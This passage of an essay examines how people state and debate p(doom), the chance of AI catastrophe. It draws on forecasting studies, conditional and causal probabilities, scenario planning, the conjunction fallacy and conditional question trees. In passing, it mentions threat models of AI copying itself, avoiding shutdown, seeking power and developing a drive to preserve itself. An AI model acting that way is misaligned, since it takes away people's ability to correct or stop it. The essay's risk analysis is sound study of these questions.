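2. The sceptic gives it a 10% chance. He would go to 5.5% or to 0.5%, and weighted by those chances this averages 1%.
3. They are now 19 points apart. They would be 20.5 points apart after the discovery and 13.5 points apart without it.
4. If the true chance of the discovery is 30%, midway between their two estimates, the expected gap is 0.3 × 20.5 + 0.7 × 13.5 = 15.6 points.

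In this example the alarming discovery would widen the gap, because it would raise both their estimates, hers by slightly more. The gap narrows in expectation only because they also disagree about how likely the discovery is. If both had given it the same, correct probability, the expected gap would have stayed at 19 points, however they planned to revise their estimates.

The best crux that Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the median pair of participants' disagreement by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. People often argue about AI's economic effects and its progress in many abilities, but these were weak cruxes.

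The two groups also looked to different evidence. The concerned participants' top questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. So an experiment that settled one side's biggest doubt might not change the other side's view.

The groups were much closer when asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%. The disasters included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. Because the question changed both the period and the event, it is unclear how much of the sceptics' increase from 0.12% came from the extra nine centuries and how much from adding disasters that people would survive.

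Timing clearly mattered, though. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones extinct.

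The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common these views are. Still, its responses illustrate that a low estimate may be a poor guide to someone's attitude. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one sceptic wrote. Another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. That participant is a counterexample to Shapira's claim that policy follows from p(doom), at least between 1% and 25%.

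### Do the sceptics just not know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested Samin's suspicion on a broader group. He surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, two thirds of them academics. They rated how well they knew technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. He then gave each person one of four short readings and asked them to rate the statements again.

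Field identifies two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs", and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The clusters come from correlations between answers, some of them modest, so people may instead fall along a continuous spectrum, with many in the middle.

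The less worried respondents did know less about safety research. *Scalable oversight* means ways of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% had the same familiarity with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. (Field's abstract describes this as the share who had heard of it, which understates how many had.)

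He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence for this is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at only 0.23 with disagreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship that supported the survey. They know the vocabulary because they chose to work on the danger, and their answers could produce some of the correlation.

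The readings barely changed anyone's mind. A vivid account of imminent superintelligence had much the same effect as a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. But the superforecasters in the 2023 study had 80 hours and hardly changed their minds either. Some sceptics haven't come across the arguments, while others know them well and find them unconvincing, and an estimate such as 0.1% doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

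The worried and the unworried agree on some things. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone could consistently hold both views if they thought the risk was 2% and that newspapers implied it was 50%.

### Asking for the total or for its parts

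Yudkowsky proposes replacing p(doom) with the question "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" We would learn much more from a good answer than from a percentage. Ines might name a programme of safety testing, and Omar a treaty that bans superintelligence. One commenter recalled that a fruitless argument about free speech quickly ended in agreement once he described the rules he wanted for social media.

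But the question is hard to answer quickly. The commenters who discussed it couldn't agree on who would carry out the policy, whether several partial measures would count, or how small the remaining risk had to be to qualify as prevention. One said he had no idea what the question meant. The user who posted Yudkowsky's thread likes the question but admits it is noticeably harder than p(doom), for which most people probably already have some answer.

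Conditional probabilities are easier to give, and they can help show where people disagree. Shapira's question to Ball and Tegmark assumed no further regulation, which removed their guesses about what governments will do and exposed how differently they saw the technology. But people forget the condition. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread warned that others would quote the answer to such a question as an unconditional forecast, and Shapira himself later cited Tegmark's 90% as his p(doom) without mentioning the condition.

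A single conditional question can also miss the disagreement. Suppose two people both think superintelligence would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, but one gives it a 90% chance of arriving this century and the other 10%. They agree on the conditional probability, but their unconditional probabilities are 45% and 5%. Unconditional probabilities will differ if people disagree about any part of the estimate, unless another disagreement cancels it out, so it is better to ask for these first when people don't yet know what they disagree about.

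The conditional questions then locate the disagreement. In the 2023 study, the medians of 0.12% and 20% showed a very large disagreement but not its source. The groups gave almost the same probability of powerful AI by 2100, so that wasn't the explanation. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's total by its probability of arrival gives a risk of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned once it arrives. (Dividing medians is only approximate.) Nearly all of the gap was therefore about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and the participants could next ask how soon it would far surpass people, what goals it would develop and how well society would respond.

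If two people have only a few minutes, a reasonable compromise would be to ask for the total probability of catastrophe and then for the chance that superintelligence arrives. Ines and Omar would appear to agree on the first question, then learn from the second that they disagree.

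## Whether conditional probabilities and scenarios can replace the unconditional number

Many critics of p(doom) accept forecasting but want people to give the risk on each path that AI development might take, or to describe one path in detail, instead of giving a single total. Both alternatives supply information that the total leaves out, but a reader can't calculate the overall chance of catastrophe from either without knowing how likely the paths are.

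Suppose Maya and Erik agree about how dangerous AI would be on each of three paths. In an unrestrained race, companies build ever stronger systems without binding safety rules. In regulated development, the leading countries enforce such rules. In a moratorium, they enforce a long halt. Maya and Erik disagree only about which path governments will take.

| Path | Risk on this path | Maya's path weight | Points in Maya's total | Erik's path weight | Points in Erik's total |
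|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained race | 30% | 0.6 | 18 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Regulated development | 10% | 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Moratorium | 2% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Unconditional probability** | | | **21.2%** | | **11.6%** |

Someone who sees only the risk in each scenario can work out that the total lies between 2% and 30%. A little information about how likely each scenario is narrows this range a lot. If Maya adds only that a race is more likely than not, her total must be at least 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%.

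A reader needs both the conditional risks and the path weights to calculate the unconditional number. A reader who knows all three risks and Maya's unconditional 21.2% still can't work out her weights, because that total fits any chance of a moratorium from zero to about 31%.

An AI researcher may reasonably give only the three risks, because she knows about AI and not about politics. Someone else still has to supply the weights, perhaps a specialist in arms control.

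### What the conditional risks add

Maya's conditional risks, unlike her total, can be used to compare ways of reducing the risk. Each percentage point of probability that moves from the race to regulated development lowers her total by 0.2 points, and each point that moves from the race to a moratorium lowers it by 0.28. On her figures, a shift to regulation achieves over two thirds of what an equal shift to a moratorium would, which matters if regulation is much easier to pass.

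Erik would calculate the same gains, because he accepts the same risks. If he and Maya had compared only their totals, they might have argued about whether AI is dangerous, even though they agree that it is.

A world government that could choose which scenario happens would need to know only the risk in each one. Everyone else, including the donor choosing between the careful and the rushed company, also needs to know how likely each scenario is. For example, a safety technique that cuts the risk in a race from 30% to 25% lowers the overall risk by three percentage points for Maya, who thinks a race is 60% likely, but by only one point for Erik, who thinks it is 20% likely.

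Even a correct conditional probability is also of little use for predicting what will happen if its condition is very unlikely to be met. A commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* objected to conditioning on somebody building superintelligence with present techniques. The commenter argued that this will never happen, because developers will use whatever methods exist by then, so the resulting estimate could drastically overstate the danger.

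### Risk given a moratorium is not the effect of a moratorium

The 2% in the table is the risk in futures where governments adopt a moratorium, so it doesn't show that a moratorium would reduce the risk from 30% to 2%. Those futures may be safer for other reasons. For example, governments that can agree on a halt probably trust each other more than those that can't.

The following invented breakdown fits Maya's figures. It merges the race and regulated development into "no moratorium".

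| Governments | Moratorium | Chance of this future | Risk in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Yes | 0.09 | 1% |
| Cooperative | No | 0.21 | 8% |
| Hostile | Yes | 0.01 | 11% |
| Hostile | No | 0.69 | 28% |

1. The risk given a moratorium is (0.09 × 1% + 0.01 × 11%) / 0.10 = 2%, as before.
2. The risk given no moratorium is (0.21 × 8% + 0.69 × 28%) / 0.90 = 23.3%. A moratorium therefore appears to remove 21.3 points.
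3. Now suppose something imposed a moratorium regardless of what the governments were like. The risk would be 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 11% = 8%.
4. If something ruled a moratorium out, the risk would be 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 28% = 22%. The actual effect of a moratorium is 14 points.

About a third of the treaty's apparent benefit comes from the kind of governments that sign it. A campaigner who pressures hostile governments into signing should expect a risk of 11%, rather than the 2% in Maya's table, because those governments are likely to cheat.

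The error can also make a good policy look harmful. Suppose governments halt AI only after a serious accident, in a world where the risk of catastrophe would otherwise be 60%, and the halt cuts it to 20%. In worlds without such an accident, there is no halt and the risk is 10%. The conditional probabilities are then 20% with a halt and 10% without. The halt seems to double the risk, though it actually cuts it by two thirds, because governments halt AI only in the more dangerous worlds.

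The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes the two quantities by writing P(C | M) for the risk when we learn that M has happened, and P(C | do(M)) for the risk when somebody makes M happen. Yudkowsky's request for "action-conditional" doom makes most sense as a request for P(C | do(M)). The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists, as part of the institute's work, "conditional policy forecasts" for finding promising policies, and these also need P(C | do(M)).

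Forecasters don't always specify whether their conditional probabilities describe causes or only correlations. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the same institute, illustrates its method with an invented case in which a vaccinated person is half as likely to catch a disease. The vaccine might cause all of that difference, or vaccinated people might also avoid crowds. In a footnote, the researchers say that the links in their trees can be causal but needn't be, and that they didn't ask experts about causes. They didn't need to, because they were looking for early signs of danger, but someone choosing a policy would need to know the causes.

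The do probabilities also can't replace ordinary conditional probabilities when you calculate the total probability, because the law of total probability holds only for the ordinary ones. Weighting 8% by 0.1 and 22% by 0.9 gives 20.6% instead of the correct 21.2%. Someone who wants to know how worried to be and what to do needs both kinds of probability.

### Forecasting something you can influence

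The fullest version of the complaint that p(doom) is fatalistic comes from the LessWrong critic whose own model of superintelligence puts it near 100%. He asks how likely you are to say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute. Someone watching you might estimate the probability, but you can decide whether to say it. In his view, people who forecast their own future like spectators may forget that they have a choice.

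He also thinks that announcing a forecast can change the outcome. If he told his wife that they had an 8% chance of divorcing within five years, she might take it as a lack of commitment and answer with 14%, which would worry him. Likewise, when the head of a company or country says that rivals won't slow down, the rivals learn that the speaker doesn't plan to slow down either. He has also met people whose p(doom) is low because they expect humanity to see the danger and stop, but listeners who hear only the number may conclude that nobody needs to stop.

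In the three-path example, suppose that a forecast of 30% convinces every government that the others are racing, so they all race, and that a forecast of 10% convinces them that the others will regulate, so they all regulate. Either forecast comes true if a trusted forecaster announces it, so the forecaster can't choose between them by accuracy.

Suppose that alarm makes people careful, so that the risk equals 30% minus half of the forecast everybody believes. A forecast of 0% leads to a risk of 30%, and a forecast of 30% leads to a risk of 15%. The only accurate forecast is 20%, since 30 − 10 = 20. To find that figure, a forecaster has to predict how the audience will react.

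One reader replied that a belief can already take your own choices into account. He could put the chance of his saying "Zimbabwe" near zero because he was typing alone and had no reason to speak. The critic agreed that this is fine once you have made the choice, but said he worried about people who never notice that they have a choice.

The more damaging reply is that one person's choices probably change the probability very little. The same reader thought that the difference between his best and worst choices probably changed p(doom) by less than 0.01 percentage points. Another commenter had been telling people that you can't sensibly give a probability to something that depends on your own actions. The people he told this to asked whether he really believed he could shift the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of per cent, and he admitted that this was a pretty good reply.

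He and others answered that people don't decide in isolation. If a thousand people reason much as you do, your choice is evidence of what they will choose, and a thousand shifts of 0.01 points would come to ten points if they added up. People give a similar reason for voting, even though one vote almost never decides an election. But a sceptic in the discussion expected this link between people's decisions to weaken very quickly as their ways of thinking diverge. The size of the effect depends almost entirely on how many people reason alike about AI, and nobody knows that number.

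A large group effect would give members of the group a reason to think harder about what to do, but the forecast would still be meaningful. One commenter compares himself to the captain of a school football team playing top professionals. The captain should try everything he can think of to win, without expecting to. Another commenter, a forecaster, says that the rise in their p(doom) from 70% to 80% made them check whether they were doing the most helpful things.

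The objection is strongest when the speaker partly controls which path is taken. If an American president gives a moratorium a 10% chance, foreign governments will take that as a statement of American intentions. A survey respondent doesn't have this problem, though a widely publicised survey median might. In either case, the remedy is to give the conditional figures as well. The critic himself would amend a forecast of two degrees of global warming by adding "if we keep going down this path". Someone who says "30% if the race continues" isn't predicting that the race will continue, so the statement gives nobody a reason to give up on stopping it.

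That remedy keeps the total and adds a few words to it. The total may also sound less fatalistic to the public than critics fear. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who is critical of p(doom) points out that the Doomsday Clock worked as rhetoric because everyone understood it as a plea to politicians to reverse course.

### Asking for a policy instead

Instead of asking for any probability, Yudkowsky asks what minimum policy would prevent extinction. Readers objected that he hadn't said how small the risk must be for a policy to count as preventing it, and the three-path table shows that the answer depends heavily on this threshold.

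| Largest risk that counts as "prevented" | Minimum policy on Maya's and Erik's figures |
|---|---|
| 50% | None |
| 10% | Regulation |
| 5% | A moratorium |
| 1% | None of the three is enough |

One participant remembered Yudkowsky saying that he would accept any solution that brought the chance of doom down to 50% or less, but couldn't find the source. If that is the standard, Maya would answer "nothing" to his question, even though she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that we all die.

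A defender thought this objection was too clever. If you ask how to fix a door and are told to replace the broken hinge, you don't complain that a new hinge only raises the probability of a working door. The defender argued that asking for a policy gets people to say what is broken. The critic replied that a door is a much easier problem than the future, and suggested imagining the same question asked in 1875, 1920 or 1945 about stopping Germany from invading France within fifty years. He would instead ask which policies best support peace, and why. He also disliked the word "minimum", since he thought nobody should aim to do as little as possible about extinction.

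One commenter did give a full answer. If AGI needs models several orders of magnitude larger than today's, he would want a permanent worldwide halt that China and the United States enforce by military treaty. If people can build it by adapting existing models for under $50 million, using ideas that fit in a few papers, he thinks perhaps no policy is enough. His answer shows that his whole view depends on how much computing power AGI needs, which no p(doom) would have revealed.

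But he gave two conditional answers without saying how likely he thinks each case is, so a listener can't tell whether he is hopeful. The question also fails to separate people who differ enormously about the danger. Someone at 90% and someone who finds even a 3% risk intolerable might both name a moratorium. Another critic in the thread thinks a person's preferred policy follows from their model of AI just as their p(doom) does, so asking about policy is no better a way to learn the model. He allows that asking about policy may help people form coalitions. Yudkowsky's question does suit that purpose better than any probability, because a political campaign needs to know who supports the same policy.

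### What scenarios are for

Scenarios come from nuclear strategy, where calculation had failed badly. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, describe how the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the US Air Force set up, tried to compute a nuclear strategy after the Second World War. The strategy from its first model was to send ageing bombers at the Soviet Union without bombs, to overwhelm the air defences, because there wasn't enough fissile material to arm them. The model left out the value of the pilots' lives. Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist, began writing scenarios instead, to give planners "ersatz experience" of a kind of war that nobody had fought.

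Businesses later gave the method more structure. Planners pick two important uncertainties and combine the extremes of each to get four possible worlds. They then work backwards from each world to work out how it could have come about. The exercise is meant to make people question their assumptions, and Scoblic and Tetlock stress that planners don't mean these worlds as predictions.

AI scenarios have an advantage over any number because they can reveal dangers a forecaster has overlooked. Someone who reads the Production Web story, for example, may notice a danger they had left out of their p(doom). When forecasters estimate a probability, they can account for paths they never thought of only by adding a vague allowance for the unknown.

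Scenarios are much worse for deciding what to prepare for. In 2020, RAND published four scenarios for China's place in the world in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. As Scoblic and Tetlock observe, these cover rise, fall and everything in between, and decision makers need to know which is most likely.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

Readers tend to supply the missing probability themselves, and do it badly. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed how easily people break the conjunction rule, which is that the probability of two things both being true can't exceed the probability of either one.

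Their best-known experiment describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In the original task, which Rapaport (2007) reproduces in *Introduction to Cognitive Science*, people ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In a simpler version with only those two statements, 85% of people chose the longer one as more probable, according to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011). That answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

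Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". They gave 86 people a list of statements to rank by probability, and each list included either "bank teller" or "feminist bank teller", but not both. Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy* reports that the feminist bank teller got an average rank of 3.3 and the plain bank teller 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. People couldn't have been contrasting the two statements, because none of them saw both.

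The effect also appears in political forecasting. *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment in which one group judged the probability of a suspension of diplomatic relations, and another judged the probability of both an invasion and a suspension. The second group, whose scenario was more detailed, gave the higher probability. Scoblic and Tetlock expect people to make the same mistake about a war with China. A war that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait may seem more likely to them than a war that starts in any way.

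People can partly overcome the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2009) repeated the Linda problem with small payments for a correct answer, and significantly fewer people got it wrong. Readers of AI scenarios receive no such payment, so they may still overestimate how likely a detailed scenario is.

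A story about AI catastrophe might have ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it. Every step will feel plausible, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Adding an eleventh step with the same 80% chance lowers the total to under 9%, even if it makes the story more convincing.

Sceptics can misuse the same arithmetic by treating the probability of one story as the probability of catastrophe. If one ten-step story that ends in catastrophe has an 11% chance, the chance of catastrophe is at least 11%, and other stories could add to it. For the same reason, a scenario's probability can't replace a path weight. Maya's 0.6 for the race covers every way a race could go, including thousands that nobody has written down.

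### Signposts

Scoblic and Tetlock propose using scenarios and forecasts to make up for each other's weaknesses. Tetlock, who ran the Good Judgment Project, knows the limits of forecasting. Even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing on events three to five years away, and they can answer only narrow questions. A question has to pass what he calls the *clairvoyance test*, which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what you meant. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails the test because a clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as a threat.

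In their solution, planners first write scenarios for the distant future. For each scenario, they then write a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would suggest whether the world is heading toward it. Finally, forecasters put probabilities on the questions and keep updating them. For a scenario in which China triumphs, the questions included whether China would control the island of Itu Aba by the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. China didn't take the island, and its economy grew by about 5%.

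A cluster of questions protects against putting too much weight on one sign, which matters because people are poor at spotting important events as they happen. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) gives the example of the gene-editing technique CRISPR. No journalist wrote about the original paper when it came out in 2012, and the technique's discoverers later won a Nobel Prize. A question about CRISPR could have entered a cluster only if somebody had already seen that it mattered.

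For AI, a signpost can change the path weights and therefore the total. Suppose Maya asks whether, by the end of 2027, the United States and China will sign an agreement that limits the size of training runs. She gives this a 5% chance if the world is on the race path, 30% if it is heading for regulated development and 80% if it is heading for a moratorium.

1. The overall chance of an agreement is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.20.
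2. If they sign, her weights become 0.03 / 0.20 = 0.15 for the race, 0.09 / 0.20 = 0.45 for regulated development and 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.40 for a moratorium. Her total falls to 0.15 × 30% + 0.45 × 10% + 0.40 × 2% = 9.8%.
3. If they don't, the weights become 0.7125, 0.2625 and 0.025, and her total rises to about 24%.
4. The two results average to her starting point: 0.2 × 9.8% + 0.8 × 24.05% = 21.2%.

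This assumes that she can learn from an agreement which path the world is on, and that the agreement doesn't change the danger on that path. It also shows that hearing no news should slightly raise her estimate of the risk, which she couldn't have learned from a scenario or a set of conditional risks.

Several organisations have worked on combining scenarios with forecasts. In October 2020, *Future Indices*, from CSET, a security and technology centre at Georgetown University, linked three scenarios for relations between the United States and China to crowd forecasts. A RAND paper, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, recommends fitting forecasts into the scenario work that intelligence analysts already do. RAND and Metaculus have since published a fuller procedure, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman. Planners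 break scenarios into drivers and signals, turn the signals into questions, and return to the scenarios when an answer surprises them. The paper doesn't report a test of whether the procedure improves decisions.

### Conditional trees

The best evidence on how to choose signposts for AI comes from McCaslin and colleagues. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each.

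1. Each person gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100.
2. They named events along the way that would change this number a lot and that had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases only if an earlier event in the tree had happened.
3. They estimated what the number would become after each event.
4. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with exact rules for resolution.
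5. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, said how likely each event was and how it would change their own probability of extinction.

The researchers then graded each question by its *value of information*, which is how far learning the answer would move a forecaster on average. There are several ways to calculate it. In a simple version, Maya's question about the agreement has a 20% chance of moving her forecast by 11.4 points and an 80% chance of moving it by 2.85, which averages to about 4.6 points. A question about a very alarming event gets a low value if the event almost certainly won't happen.

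For comparison, the researchers took ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. The table shows what share of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction answering each question would remove on average.

| Question | Source | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
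| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success of "superalignment" | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| A long-standing bet on the Turing test | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |
| Restrictions on computing power | Forecasting sites | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't significant.

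These results are rough because they come from eight raters who spent no more than a minute on each forecast. The superforecasters were all fairly sceptical about AI risk and the experts in the comparison were all very concerned, so the study can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from the effect of scepticism. The grades also depend on how people say they would change their minds, and nobody can check whether they do until the questions start to resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to the public in a contest that runs until July 2100.

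Even the best question would leave over 93% of the uncertainty in place, so answering a few well-chosen questions is unlikely to settle the argument about AI. The very low value for restrictions on computing power is striking, since such restrictions are central to most plans for a moratorium. Perhaps the forecasters thought the restrictions very unlikely, or thought extinction improbable with or without them.

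The researchers also began by asking the experts for the unconditional probability. The experts' trees then show by what factor each event would raise or lower the probability of extinction, and the researchers applied those factors to the experts' average of 17% to produce their summary figures. Without that starting figure, a reader would know that an event doubles the risk but not whether the risk started at 0.1% or 17%.

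### A combined report

A speaker can put all of this together in eight entries. Here they are for Maya, with the figures from her three paths.

| Step | Maya's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the event | Fewer than 5,000 people are alive, and AI is the direct cause |
| 2. Give the time span | Before 2100 |
| 3. State the unconditional probability | 21% |
| 4. Give a range and say what drives it | 12% to 30%, because the risk in a race could be anything from 15% to 45% |
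| 5. List the path weights | Race 0.6, regulated development 0.3, moratorium 0.1 |
| 6. List the conditional risks | Race 30%, regulated development 10%, moratorium 2%; about 8% if something imposed a moratorium on governments whatever they were like |
| 7. Date the estimate | October 2026 |
| 8. Say what would change it | An agreement between the United States and China to limit training runs by the end of 2027 (20% likely) would lower it to 10%; without one it would rise to 24% |

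The paths need definitions that leave no gaps or overlaps, or the weights won't add up to 1. For example, a ten-year race that ends in a moratorium could be counted twice. Maya could classify each future by the rules in force when someone first becomes able to build a superintelligence, and add a fourth path for futures where nobody ever can. If she already counts those futures under the other three paths, she should say so.

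It makes sense to fill in the third entry twice, first with a gut estimate and then with a figure calculated from the fifth and sixth entries. If Maya's gut estimate is 5% and her paths give 21%, at least one of them is wrong, and she can look for the error before she publishes either.

Few people will give a detailed set of conditional forecasts in casual conversation. The user who posted Yudkowsky's thread describes a detailed chart of opinions that the researcher Rob Bensinger made in 2023, and judges it too complex for anything but an occasional survey. But most of Maya's report fits into two sentences: "I'd say 21% for extinction from AI before 2100. It's 30% if the race goes on, which I think is more likely than not, 10% with proper regulation and 2% with a moratorium." A journalist who has room for only one of her figures can use the 21%, because it is the only one that doesn't have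 to be reported with a condition.
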